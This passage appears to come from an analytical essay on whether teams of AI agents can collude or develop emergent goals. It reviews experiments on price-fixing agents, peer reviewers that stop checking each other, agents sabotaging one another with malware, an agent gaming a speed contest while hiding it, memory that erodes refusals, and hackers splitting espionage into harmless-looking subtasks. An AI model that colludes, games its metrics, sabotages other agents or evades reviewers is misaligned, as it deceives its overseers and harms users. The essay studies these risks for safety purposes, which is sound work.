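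This result does not count against premise 1. The drift toward high prices comes from retraining on both sellers' pooled results, which is selection, and it resembles what happened when OpenAI's agents shared weights during training. In a composed team with fixed weights, the copies' behavior is only correlated. If the model already tends to cover for colleagues, all its copies share that tendency, but nothing strengthens it.

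Using different models should then help. Cao and Hu conclude in the June revision of *Supracompetitive Pricing Under AI Monoculture* (2026) that having several AI providers pushes prices back toward the competitive level. The experimental evidence is less encouraging. When Keppo and colleagues paired their model with a smaller one, the markup was still 21%, because the larger model led on price and the smaller one followed. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) found that groups of sellers running on different models were not always less prone to collude than groups running on the same one. Models from different companies can also be similar. The Decoder reports an 82% overlap between the answers of DeepSeek-V3 and a Qwen model to open-ended questions. Stable collusion did stop when a language model was paired with a Q-learning program, which could not interpret the language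 model's price signals. However, those two systems differ much more than most developers would want inside a team.

### How badly premise 1 fails

Premise 1 is false as a general rule, at least if "some process" means something a developer could have left out. Two groups of agents colluded without having been trained together. Keppo and colleagues turned collusion on and off in one group by changing what the prompt said about future profit, and Anthropic's seller agents agreed on price floors within three rounds.

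A defender could reply that all these models had been trained on text about cartels and many had been trained through reinforcement learning to pursue high scores, so some process had favoured colluding when it was profitable. This can't be ruled out, because no experiment has used a capable model without such training. But a defender who argues this gives up premise 4, as with the similar defence after the July incident. The members' own training does seem to matter, and it can make collusion more or less likely. The models in the auctions differed widely under the same incentive, and GPT-5.5 never accepted an offer to fix prices in the Vending-Bench Arena runs.

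How much this weakens the safety claim depends on the task. In the earlier formula, $p_0$ is the probability that a team colludes even though no process has favoured collusion. For cooperative tasks like those in COLOSSEUM, $p_0$ could be close to zero, which would leave the claim almost unchanged. For tasks that reward collusion, $p_0$ is clearly higher. Suppose it is 0.3, and training that favours collusion raises the probability to $p_1 = 0.5$. With the same values of $q$ as before, 0.8 for the jointly trained team and 0.1 for the composed one, the jointly trained team colludes with probability 0.46 and the composed team with probability 0.32. The composed team is still safer, but the jointly trained team is now only 1.4 times as likely to collude, compared with 5.6 times when $p_0$ was 0.01. These numbers are invented, and the real gap is unknown because none of these experiments compared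 untrained and jointly trained teams on the same task.

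## Whether a team can pursue a goal none of its members was given

Premise 1 covers emergent goals as well as collusion. The evidence on collusion does little to show whether emergent goals occur, because agents that fix prices are still pursuing the profit someone told them to pursue.

### A test for an emergent goal

Almost anything a group does repeatedly can look deliberate from outside, so the definition of an emergent goal needs to be strict. The team has to return to the same outcome after something pushes it away, and no member can have had that outcome as an assignment. In the coding team, an emergent goal could be confused with three other problems until someone intervenes:

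| What is going on | Example | What happens when someone intervenes |
|---|---|---|
| Emergent goal | The team locks other programmers out of the code, though no prompt mentions them | Someone restores their access, and the team shuts them out another way |
| Harmful side effect | The team's tests slow down the shop's website | Someone moves the tests to another machine, and the website stays fast |
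| A member's goal spreading | The planner's prompt favours one supplier, and soon the other agents favour it too | Someone deletes that line before the next job, and no agent favours the supplier |
| Miscoordination | The writer and the reviewer keep undoing each other's formatting | Someone gives both the same style guide, and they stop |

A team that keeps returning to an outcome does not necessarily have that outcome as a goal. The agents that flooded a shared job queue in Anthropic's experiment would probably flood it again if someone emptied it, because each would still have jobs to finish. A better test is to give the agents another way to finish their jobs, such as a forum where they can agree on turns. If the flooding stops, it was a side effect of trying to finish those jobs. The same test can show that an outcome is only a means to an assigned goal. Sellers in a cartel may push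 the price back up whenever it falls, but they would presumably stop if low prices earned them more.

A tester should also run each member alone. If the reviewer locks people out even without teammates, the tendency belongs to the model, and a team of its copies will share it.

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, formalize a similar idea. They count a group as one agent if we can predict what it does by treating its joint actions as the rational pursuit of a goal. If any goal is allowed, every group passes, because any behaviour is rational for a group that is indifferent to every outcome. They therefore call agency non-trivial only if the group's behaviour changes when the circumstances change.

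One of their examples is an actor-critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning. The actor chooses an action $a$, the critic predicts a reward $q(a)$ for it, and the environment returns the real reward $r$. Each part has its own aim:

$$\text{actor: } \max_a \, q(a) \qquad \text{critic: } \min_q \, \ell(q(a), r)$$

Here $\ell$ measures the critic's error. The actor maximises the critic's predictions and the critic minimises its error, so together they maximise the real reward, though neither does so alone. Suppose one action gives a reward of 3, another gives 5, and the pair has learned to choose the second. If someone swaps the rewards, the critic corrects its predictions and the actor switches to the first action, provided the actor still tries both occasionally.

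This pair shows that a group can have a goal that none of its parts has. But an engineer designed the pair to pursue the reward and trained both parts for it, so the example doesn't show that a composed team would acquire a goal nobody intended.

Research on teams of language models has not settled this either. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) proposes a way to measure whether a team acts as an integrated unit, and concludes that it is still unclear when teams begin to do so. According to *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026), simulated groups of agents have formed shared conventions and divided into roles, but the agents had few objectives of their own. A group can also settle on a convention without aiming for it.

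### Whether aligned parts make an aligned whole

Paul Christiano proposed building a very capable AI from many weaker agents, each aligned. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), Yudkowsky objected that aligned parts do not guarantee an aligned whole, and included Christiano's replies.

Yudkowsky borrowed a thought experiment from the philosopher John Searle, in which a person who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by following written rules. Searle argued that the system doesn't understand Chinese. Yudkowsky thinks the whole system could understand it even though the person doesn't, and that the person's good intentions would then have no effect on what the system says. Similarly, an aligned agent can apply its values only to what it understands.

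Christiano had described people who each work for a single day and pass messages along, with nobody understanding the whole task. Yudkowsky asked how such workers, who start the day with arithmetic and can learn algebra by evening, could invent an advanced method for training neural networks that depends on calculus. If they did it by blindly carrying out the steps of a larger procedure, they could not tell whether the result served good or bad ends. Worse, if the procedure searched for outputs that the workers approve of, it might find outputs that manipulate them.

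Christiano accepted much of this, but replied that he had never argued that "a system made of aligned neurons is aligned". He thought misalignment resulted from specific optimisation pressures. His plan was to start with weak agents free of such pressures, combine them into a more capable system without introducing any, and repeat. He granted that aligned agents "can implement unaligned optimization", in which case the plan fails. The two still disagreed about whether hard thinking can be broken into pieces that weak agents understand, which Christiano hoped to settle by experiment.

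Yudkowsky's argument shows that a team could have a hidden goal even if every member has been checked, but it doesn't show that this is likely. Christiano's reply is similar to premise 1, but concerns goals rather than collusion. It is reassuring about a composed team only if its builders kept out pressures that could produce a hidden goal, and an automatic search over the team's prompts could reintroduce them.

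Anderson describes a real case in which a group did harm that some of its members could not see. In a campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, hackers used Claude to split cyber-espionage into harmless-looking subtasks, which they gave to other Claude agents. The agents' individual safeguards did not protect against what the whole system did. But the hackers supplied the goal, so it did not emerge from the group.

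Many current teams understand less than their members know between them, which is nearly the opposite of the weakness Yudkowsky feared. Anthropic had groups of four agents choose between two options, in decisions such as whom to hire. The facts given to all four agents favored the wrong option, while the decisive facts were split among individual agents. With most models, groups chose correctly in 17 to 36% of 400 episodes per model, although a single agent with all the facts was almost always right. A team that can't pool a few facts is unlikely to carry out a plan that no member understands. But groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, so this weakness may not last.

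### Three agents with incompatible instructions

Anthropic ran another experiment inspired by something it had seen in real use. It told three copies of a model to rewrite the same Python program, one in Rust, one in TypeScript and one in Go. At first, none knew that the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 episodes of up to four hours for each of several Claude models.

With every model, the agents soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other. They disabled each other's accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly killed competing processes, and planted malicious code that appeared to come from another agent. One Opus 4.6 agent planned to have its Rust program identify itself as TypeScript so the TypeScript agent's monitoring script would leave it alone.

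Anthropic classified an episode as ending by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one refused to go on, and by truce if all three agreed on a resolution. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. With Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce. In many of the successful episodes, the agents apologised, removed their malicious code and asked a human to step in. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote, "I behaved badly with the cloaked daemon" (a daemon is a background program).

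The 98% figure overstates how peaceful Mythos 5 was. In some runs with Mythos 5 and the earlier Mythos Preview, an agent won by force, then reversed what it had done and agreed to a truce. The more capable models could also lock out their rivals faster.

The conflict does not seem to have been a goal of the group. The agents kept returning to it, but each was restoring its own version of the program, as its instructions required, and the three were not working toward a shared outcome. Many of them stopped when they worked out that their instructions conflicted, which would be odd if the group had been aiming for conflict.

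A clean test would be to give all three agents the same target language and see whether the sabotage disappears. Anthropic does not report such a test, but its game-building experiment is a rough substitute, since those agents shared one purpose. In that experiment, 80 copies of Opus 4.6 proposed 980 changes to the code and finished few of them, partly because the changes clashed. The agents coordinated badly, but Anthropic reports no sabotage.

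The instructions explain why the agents came into conflict, but not why they turned to malware, which nobody had asked for. Different models behaved very differently under the same instructions, so the members' dispositions must account for much of the severity. The experiment is therefore better evidence about premise 4 than about emergent goals.

A few Mythos 5 episodes come closer to an emergent goal. The agents agreed to hold a contest that the language that ran the program fastest would win. The Rust agent looked for measures that seemed neutral but would favour Rust, and warned itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". Rust won, and the other two agents gave up what their users had asked for.

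No one had told any of the agents to let speed decide, and two of them followed the group's rule over their own assignments. But the outcome, a program in Rust, was what one member had aimed for from the start. We also don't know whether the group would have defended this outcome. If someone had reinstalled the Python version after the contest, and the Go agent had restored the Rust version without being asked, we would have a much better case for calling it the group's goal.

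### How goals spread from one agent to another

If one agent's goal spreads to the rest, the team can look as though it has a goal of its own. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied how easily this happens. In one experiment, six agents shared a coding project. One agent's prompt gave it an ideology and urged it to convert the others, which it could do only by sending messages. The researchers developed such prompts by having a language model rewrite them over several generations and keeping the versions that spread best.

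A devotion to whales spread through a team of Claude Haiku 4.5 agents, which began writing software to translate whale calls. The belief that AI should dominate humans spread among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and a Qwen model, but not on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Some agents that adopted this belief discussed "purging" teammates that hadn't. These goals don't count as emergent, because the experimenters gave them to one member of each team.

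In a second experiment, agents met in pairs and kept no memory of each conversation except what they saved in files. Some ideas changed as they passed between agents but still spread as well as before. A call for AI rights lost its position on rights and became a ritual of treating the next mind as real. A message about American dominance turned into remarks about the Linux system the agents were running on. Nobody had assigned these later versions to any agent, so they come closer to the definition. But they lasted because the original prompt had told agents to pass the idea on.

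The spread was also easy to stop. A short warning about self-spreading ideas in an agent's prompt made the agent almost completely immune, even when the researchers tried to breed ideas that could get past the warning. Some warned agents persuaded the sender to delete the idea from its files. Papadopoulos and colleagues also found that no idea had spread very successfully on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, despite several attempts there. They conclude that the risk is real but currently limited. However, they bred their ideas mainly against two fairly small models, and an idea that arose naturally or came from a more skilled designer might spread further.

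Newer results are less reassuring. *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (Das, Tay and colleagues, 2026) studied agents with a goal they could not yet act on. In one scenario, a prompt led an agent to regard a folder of documents as a security risk, but the agent had no permission to delete it and left a note in its memory. A later agent with an ordinary prompt and an unrelated task read the note and deleted the folder, which was the only copy of the team's operating instructions.

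Across 20 such scenarios, the later agent carried out the goal in 58% of runs when the first agent's prompt had stated the goal, and in 18% when the prompt had described only what the agent cared about. Without either kind of prompt, the later agent never carried out the goal. Screening the notes before they entered memory reduced the spread but did not end it. A warning about ideas that come with instructions to copy them might not help much either, because many of these notes look like ordinary advice from a colleague.

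In the 18% of runs, the first agent had been told what to value but not what to do. But Das and colleagues used an automated search to find prompts that led to the bad action, so the figure doesn't show how often this would happen by accident. One agent also had the goal before the other did, so this is another case of a member's goal spreading.

### Whether groups drift toward ambitious goals

The message board used by the group that formed at OpenAI in July 2026 came back after OpenAI had wiped an earlier one. This doesn't show that the group had a goal of its own, because each new agent had a test to pass and could have started a board for that reason alone. The agents that gave up their own tests to help the group are harder to explain this way. Anderson says such behaviour could mean either that contact with the group made each agent worse, or that the group was itself an agent, less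 aligned than its members. Removing the original members one at a time could help show which is right, because a goal that belonged to the group should outlast the agents that started it. Nobody has reported trying this.

Anderson also predicts that groups that form without permission will tend to have more ambitious goals than the agents they form from. One reason is that an ambitious goal takes more computing power and more permissions, so an agent that has one is more likely to get stuck alone and look for help. Anderson expects that as models improve, the agents that still get stuck will mostly be those with the most ambitious goals.

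The July agents did look for others after getting stuck, but their goal was modest, since they only needed to pass a test. Some of their tasks were impossible, and even a more capable agent would get stuck on those. Developers will presumably keep setting impossible tasks by mistake, so agents may keep forming groups to pursue modest goals.

Anderson's second mechanism, drift, operates inside a group. Agents sometimes pick up new goals, and more ambitious goals should spread further because they give agents more reason to seek influence over others. Redwood Research's earlier essay *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* made a similar argument about agents that share a long-term memory. In its example, an AI dislikes how its developer treats AI systems. The AI usually does nothing important about this, but it occasionally leaves a note to make later copies care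 more.

Whether drift favours ambition depends on two quantities. If each agent that holds a goal tries to persuade $n$ others, and each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, then it converts on average

$$R = n \times p$$

new agents, and the goal spreads if $R$ is above 1. Anderson's argument is that ambition raises $n$. But the experiments suggest that $p$ may be lower for the goals we should worry about. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that harmful ideas spread less well than harmless ones, and that ideas often became milder as agents retold them. In the runs by Das and colleagues where the prompt stated the goal, clearly harmful goals reached and moved the later agent 48% of the time, compared with 68% for goals that were merely undesirable.

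With invented numbers, a modest goal with $n = 3$ and $p = 0.5$ has an $R$ of 1.5. An ambitious goal with $n = 6$ and $p = 0.2$ has a lower $R$ of 1.2, but if $n$ rose to 10, its $R$ would be 2. An ambitious goal, such as saving the whales, need not be harmful. We can't tell from the experiments how much ambition raises $n$, because the prompts in most of them told the agent to spread the idea or hinted that it should.

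The third mechanism is selection through repeated clean-ups, as with the wiped message board. Anderson infers that the persistent, well-hidden groups that survive will also be more ambitious. That inference is doubtful, because a group can be very persistent in pursuing a small goal. Agents at OpenAI built a new board after the wipe, and they were still only trying to pass their tests.

Anderson acknowledges that the July incident gives "mixed evidence", since the group never moved on to a larger goal, and that drift is the more speculative part of the argument. Anderson also says it is unclear whether ambitious goals spread more easily once we correct for how often agents try to spread them, which is the question about $p$. Redwood Research also called its version of the risk "currently speculative".

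One commenter on *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* expected selection during use to be weaker and more benign than reinforcement learning. The commenter argued that if training has not made a model seek power, selection among its written memories is very unlikely to do so later. The commenter thought this argument was weaker if developers fight such tendencies hard during training and then ignore them during use.

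If the commenter is right, drift is a smaller risk for a composed team than what its members learned in training. An experiment could test this by giving some agents an ambitious goal and others a modest one, without telling any of them to spread their goal, and counting how often they try to spread it and how often they succeed.

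## How a team adapts without any change in its members' weights

Premise 3 of the safety argument is that no process that favours collusion has acted on a composed team. By definition, a composed team has not been trained jointly, but selection can also happen without changing weights. It needs behaviour that varies, a score, and a place for the higher-scoring behaviour to persist, which can be as simple as a text file. Gradient-free adaptation is a lasting change in a team's behaviour that comes through its memory, context, prompts or structure while its members' weights stay fixed.

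The coding team could adapt in five such ways:

| Route | What survives | Score that decides | Speed in experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback in the agents' context | Behaviour that earned a good result | Reward after each task | Two to six tasks |
| Written reflections | Lessons the agents draw from their results | The same reward | The next task |
| Shared memory | Records of successful jobs | Customer ratings or test results | One highly rated job |
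| Automatic search | A prompt or a team structure | Average score on a set of tasks | 3 to 20 rounds |
| Developers comparing versions | The version with the best numbers | Pass rates, errors or sales | One comparison |

None of these routes favours collusion in itself. As with training, that depends on what the score rewards.

### Two agents that stopped checking each other

In *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction*, Shi, Zhang and Yang (2026) had two agents work side by side for ten episodes. In each episode, each agent did its own task, such as deciding whether a piece of code had a bug, and then judged whether the other agent had done its task correctly. An agent had to reject the other's work unless it had received the complete log of how the other had done it.

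*PROVE*, which reuses this game, reports that a log was usually between 3,000 and 17,000 characters long, while an agent could send only five messages of 200 characters each. The log therefore never arrived, and rejecting was the only verdict that followed the rule.

The program running the game then awarded 10 points for each verdict that matched the truth about the work, whether or not the log had arrived. If an agent obeyed the rule and rejected correct work, the program told it that its verdict was wrong. Each agent then wrote a short private reflection on why the episode had earned its reward, and carried it into the next episode along with the rest of its history.

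Across ten models, the two agents came to accept each other's work without the log in 93.6% of trajectories (complete runs of the game), but never in the first episode. By the fourth episode, one agent had written to itself, "I shouldn't automatically reject when the raw log is missing", and then accepted the work.

By the sixth episode, every agent running Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, had accepted at least once without the log. An agent had a 30% chance of giving in after the program had contradicted one rejection and an 83% chance after three. Once an agent had earned points by accepting without the log, it did so again in the next episode 98% of the time. Models that did better on the tasks were not safer; Claude Opus 4.6 did best, and its pairs colluded in 82% of episodes.

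The game encouraged this behaviour. The agents' instructions were to maximise reward while complying with the rule, and to use finished episodes to do better in later ones. The rule also made it impossible to approve good work, and many human colleagues would have bent it too. In *Sticky Collusion* (2026), Cahyono calls the first acceptance a reasonable adaptation to a rule that nobody could usefully follow. But the agents did stop checking. In games with and without the message limit, the Qwen agents rejected only a quarter of the faulty work.

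### Why accepting pays

Let $p$ be the probability that the other agent's work is correct. For an agent that has not received the log, the expected points from its own verdict are

$$\text{accept: } 10p \qquad\qquad \text{reject: } 10(1-p)$$

An agent gets 10 points for judging the other's work correctly and another 10 if the other judges its work correctly, but its own verdict affects only the first 10. The Qwen agents were right about 87% of the time, so accepting was worth 8.7 points on average and rejecting 1.3. Accepting scores higher whenever the other agent is more likely to be right than wrong. Each agent then does better by accepting, whatever the other does, so the two can end up approving each other's work without ever agreeing to. Some pairs did agree to it openly. In one of Cahyono's runs, an agent proposed, "let's agree to accept if our conclusions seem reasonable".

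An obvious repair is to punish an agent for accepting work that turns out to be wrong. *PROVE* works out how large the penalty would have to be, using a simpler scale on which a right verdict earns +1 and a wrong one −1. If accepting wrong work costs an extra $\lambda$, accepting without the log still pays better when

$$p-(1-p)(1+\lambda) > (1-p)-p, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad \lambda < \frac{4p-2}{1-p}$$

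At $p = 0.87$ the penalty has to exceed about 11, and it rises steeply as the agents improve:

| How often the other agent is right | Penalty needed to make rejecting pay |
|---|---|
| 60% | 1 |
| 75% | 4 |
| 87% | 11.4 |
| 95% | 36 |
| 99% | 196 |

When agents are reliable, they rarely submit wrong work, so the penalty for approving it has to be much larger to deter a reviewer from approving without checking. Suppose a developer sets the penalty at 12 and this is enough. If the developer then replaces the models with better ones that are right 95% of the time, approving without checking once again earns more reward than checking, even though the reward scheme hasn't changed.

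Penalizing every acceptance made without the log, whether or not the acceptance was correct, avoids this problem because the penalty doesn't depend on $p$. The training method in *PROVE* uses a reward of this kind and removes nearly all of the collusion. But the penalty requires someone outside the team to check whether the log arrived.

### A habit kept in text

Pan, Jones and colleagues described the general pattern in 2024 in *Feedback Loops with Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*. In ordinary reward hacking, training strengthens a behaviour that exploits a fault in the score. In the in-context version, the model sees its earlier attempts and the feedback on them, and moves toward whatever the feedback favours. *COBALT* (2026) gave models results from incorrect tests, which they could not change, while they were writing code. Even the latest models showed considerable in-context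 reward hacking.

In the game that Shi and colleagues designed, the agents seem to have persuaded themselves to accept without the log. Of 100 agents running on Qwen3.6, 98 wrote a reflection that relaxed the rule before they first did so. After such a reflection, an agent that had been rejecting switched to accepting in the next episode 63.8% of the time, compared with 11.4% after any other reflection. With Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 97.2% and zero.

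These numbers don't prove that the reflections caused the change, because an agent that is about to give in would probably write such a reflection anyway. Cahyono tested what keeps the habit going once it has formed. The experiment used 15 pairs from each of three models, and saved each pair's history at the point where both agents had accepted each other's work for the second time. Cahyono then continued from the same history several times over, with one change each time. The figures are the share of later episodes in which both agents accepted without the log:

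| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops and the agents know it | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Unexplained 10-point fine for each such acceptance | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| The same fine, with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops, reflections deleted | 66% | 100% | 90% |
| Reward stops, past messages deleted | 0% | 100% | 45% |
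| Reward stops, all memory deleted | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With the fine in place, an agent that accepts without the log can never earn more than zero from its verdict, and one that rejects can never earn less. The agents still mostly accepted. So a score that no longer applies can keep shaping a team's behavior through the record it left, much as a past reward does through weights. Deleting the reflections made little difference, which suggests they matter more for starting the habit than for keeping it.

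The habit was also narrow, because the agents had learned that a summary was good enough for this rule, not that they should be loyal to their partner in general. In a smaller test, an auditor asked GPT-6-Luna agents whether the complete log had arrived, and told them that an honest "no" would take 10 points from their partner. The agents that had been colluding told the truth in all 60 cases. They also rarely accepted work when their partner admitted that it might be wrong.

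### Memory that builds up over many jobs

*DriftGuard* (2026) describes persistent memory as a standard part of commercial agents. According to *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), the usual design stores records of jobs that got good feedback and retrieves them when similar jobs come up. Ratings therefore determine which jobs stay in memory. If customers of the coding team give five stars to tickets that close within the hour, the team's memory fills up with examples of quick approvals.

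In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) measured how such memories affect an agent's safety. They had a coding agent work through three rounds of ordinary programming problems and write down the strategies it learned. The agent's refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 99.4% before this exercise to 54.4% when it was given its own notes.

A simulated customer-service agent changed more abruptly. Shao and colleagues tested it with ten queries every ten rounds over 100 rounds, and it did well until round 60. Between rounds 50 and 60, it had granted an unreasonable refund request and received a high rating, and from then on it treated refunds as a way to earn high ratings. This single case shows how fast an agent can change, but not how often that happens. In a broader test, models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were given memories of past actions and their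 ratings. In more than 60% of cases, they followed what had been rated well, against the interests of the user or the company. They never did so without the memories. However, the researchers had written the memories themselves to make the shortcut tempting.

Even memories of harmless tasks can make agents less safe. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), agents stored only experiences from benign household tasks, yet attempts to make them do something unsafe soon succeeded more often, and no model returned to its original level of safety. A plausible reason is that memories of successful tasks almost all show an agent doing what it was asked, so refusing comes to look unusual.

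Two other papers study behavior closer to a reviewer's work. *The Memory Trap* (2026) reports that agents that remembered a user asking for kindness later endorsed incorrect work, and agents that remembered a legitimate repair to a test later hid broken safeguards behind passing tests. The stronger Claude models also cheated more with memory than without it on coding tasks designed to tempt them. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) points out that when software shortens an agent's memory by keeping whatever helps with the current task, it can drop a safety rule before the rule is needed.

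If agents share a memory, one agent's score can change another's behaviour. *Memory Contagion* (2026) considers an agent whose evaluator prefers long answers. The agent stores its long, highly rated answers, and a second agent that reads them starts to write long answers too, even though its own evaluator has no such preference. The paper found that this doesn't happen in every system, and that when it does, the cause is mostly what the memories contain, not how the software retrieves them. In the same way, a reviewer in the coding team could pick up the writer's sense of what counts as finished, although nobody scored the reviewer for speed.

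How the damage adds up over time is less clear. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) calculates that if an agent loses 1% of its compliance with safety rules at every update, the loss after 50 updates is

$$1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 0.40$$

and no single step would alarm anyone. That is arithmetic and not a measurement. In the household experiments most of the loss came early, and the customer-service agent changed in one jump, so a team that seems stable after a month may not be declining slowly at all.

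Nearly all of these experiments used single agents and measured refusals or mistakes. They show that memory can put an agent under selection pressure, which is enough to refute the broad form of premise 3. The evidence that this pressure can produce collusion comes mainly from Shi and colleagues and from Cahyono.

### Automatic search over prompts and structures

Automatic optimisers, like the one Bai and Shi used, select prompts explicitly. In *GEPA* (2025), the optimiser adds a rewritten prompt to the pool it builds later versions from only if the rewrite scores higher than the prompt it came from. Some optimisers are built for teams. *What Should the Reflector See?* (2026) mentions one that tunes all the agents' prompts together and accounts for how they affect each other.

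*Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (Tian, 2026) applied such a search to two competing sellers. Both ran on GPT-5.2 and shared one block of strategic advice, which was empty at first. They played four markets for 30 periods each, then another model rewrote the advice to raise profits. After three rounds, each seller's profit was closer to what it would earn under a monopoly, and prices were much steadier. The sellers also behaved this way in markets they hadn't seen.

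The search improved the sellers' coordination but didn't raise their total profit by a statistically significant amount. It also didn't create the collusion, because the sellers already charged more than the competitive price when the advice was empty.

Tian had forbidden the optimiser to include specific prices or to turn the advice into a secret channel, and the resulting prompt reads like a pricing manual. It recommends, for example, that if competitors' prices drift upward, a seller should follow and keep a stable discount relative to them. This is sensible advice for one seller, but when two sellers follow it, neither has much reason to fear being undercut, and their prices can ratchet up together. A reviewer checking the prompt for signs of a cartel could easily approve it.

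Searches can also change how a team divides its work. Shao and colleagues ran an optimiser called AFlow for 20 rounds on a programming benchmark. The system started as a single model call and ended as three independent attempts followed by a step that combined them into one answer. The original system refused 36.3% of harmful requests and the optimised one refused 5.6%, although the search had not used any harmful requests.

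Nothing about the new structure looks dangerous, but the drop is close to what simple arithmetic would predict. Suppose each of the three attempts refuses with probability 0.363, independently of the others, and the last step always prefers an answer to a refusal. The system then refuses only if all three attempts do, which has a probability of

$$0.363^3 \approx 0.048$$

This can't be the exact explanation, because some requests are more obviously harmful than others, so real refusals are not independent. But Shao and colleagues found that the last step tended to pick the more detailed answer, such as working malicious code over a harmless imitation. The team structure, selected only for its score on programming ability, undid some of its members' safety training.

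Gradient-free search may still be weaker than training. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026), reinforcement learning found more loopholes in regulations than methods that left the weights unchanged. One of those methods, a prompt optimiser, produced the most severe exploits, but many were vague or infeasible. If this holds generally, a search over prompts is less likely than joint training to discover elaborate collusion. But the agents in the peer-verification game found a simple form of collusion within six episodes.

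### Keeping whichever version scores best

Developers who try several versions of a prompt and keep the one that scores best are selecting for whatever the score measures, even if they don't use an optimiser.

In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), Wahi reports on months of running such comparisons automatically, mostly for software that reviews contracts. One early system was supposed to improve a prompt for rating code from 1 to 5. A proposed change replaced all the rating criteria with a placeholder. The model then produced text that the software couldn't read, and the software filled in a 3 for every rating. Because the human ratings averaged close to 3, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system adopted the change. In another case, agents found stored answer keys and passed every test, although their true pass rate was 68%.

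Nobody in these cases wanted to cheat, and the ruined prompt could hardly have had a plan. The danger grows with the number of versions. Wahi's *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) illustrates this with five possible results and a flawed grader:

| Result | How often it turns up | True quality | Grader's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| B | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| C | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 |
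| D | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| E | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 |

A developer who takes the first result gets an average true quality of 0.31. Keeping the highest-scoring of eight results raises the average to 0.68, because C usually wins. But with 100 results, at least one overrated result, D or E, turns up about 98% of the time and beats C. The average falls to 0.29, which is worse than taking the first result. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that this rise and fall is unavoidable for a broad class of selection methods. The pattern does depend on the kind of errors the grader makes, since a grader that overrates everything by the same amount still ranks the results correctly.

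An engineer who compares three hand-written prompts for the reviewer agent probably makes the team better. A company that tries thousands of prompts and keeps the one with which the team closes the most tickets is much more likely to end up with a reviewer that approves faked tests, if any of the prompts leads to that.

### Whether people can read and erase what a team has learned

A defender of the safety claim can still reply that text is much easier to inspect and change than weights. People can read a memory or a prompt, compare it with an earlier version, and edit or delete it. This is a real advantage, and the experiments partly support it. Shi and colleagues found that agents with a shorter history colluded less. When Cahyono deleted all of the agents' memory, the collusion stopped in all 45 pairs. No remedy this simple and complete exists for a habit in the weights.

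A team that forgets everything is less useful, because it must relearn how the shop's software works on every ticket. *PROVE* objects to short histories for this reason. A compromise might be to keep only the most recent jobs. In a test with five GPT-6-Luna pairs whose reward had stopped, pairs that remembered only their last two episodes stopped colluding at once. Pairs that remembered the last five stopped within a few episodes, as the rewarded episodes dropped out of memory. This worked because the reward had ended. A team that still earns points for unchecked approval would keep adding new examples to its memory.

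Selectively editing memory is less dependable than fully resetting it. When Cahyono deleted one part of the memory (the messages, the reflections or the reasons agents gave for their verdicts), collusion continued in eight of nine combinations of part and model. Replacing one of the two agents didn't reliably help. As long as the reward continued, a newcomer running on a different model was colluding with the remaining agent within five episodes in 69 of 90 runs. Shao and colleagues told agents to treat their memories only as references and decide for themselves, which reduced unsafe behaviour from 71.8% to 51.4% of cases.

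People can read a team's memory, but according to *DriftGuard*, the content of an entry doesn't reveal whether it caused an agent to go wrong. Harmful notes can be true and well meant, such as the record of a legitimate test repair. People who want to edit the memory therefore first have to find out which entries matter by running the team with and without them.

Removing the cause of the collusion worked better. When Cahyono lifted the message limit so that complete logs could arrive, agents that had been colluding read the logs and accepted only 2 of 135 pieces of deliberately faulty work. This is encouraging for developers who, like Cahyono, know which rule or score is at fault.

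Premise 3 therefore holds only for a composed team that keeps no memory between jobs, gets little feedback within a job, and runs on prompts and a structure that nobody has tuned against results. Drexler recommended something close to this, but few companies would want to accept those limits. For any other team, $q$, the probability in the earlier formula that some process has favoured collusion, depends on what the team's scores reward and how long the team has been running.

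Still, what a team learns through text normally stays with that team, unlike a habit in a model's weights, which is present wherever the model is used. A habit in one shop's memory store reaches another shop only if someone copies the store. But Wahi points out that developers may train later models on outputs that an optimised prompt produced and a judge selected, and in that case the habit moves into the weights.

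## How far training and inspecting individual models reaches into a team's behaviour

When a team's bad habit lies in its memory or in the way it divides up work, retraining one of its models may do little about it. The claim that composed teams are harder to align generalises from cases like this, in five steps:

1. Gradient-based safeguards and white-box inspection act on one model at a time.
2. A team's behaviour depends on how its members interact, and it is not visible in any one of them.
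3. Therefore neither training nor inspection reaches the team's behaviour.
4. Only prompts and tests remain.
5. Prompts and tests are inadequate.

If all five hold, a composed team escapes every safeguard that works through weights. Steps 4 and 5 matter only as far as step 3 is true, and step 3 does not follow from the two before it. A team has no weights of its own, so everything it does is an output of one of its members. In the notation used earlier for policy gradients, the probability of a complete run $\tau$ is

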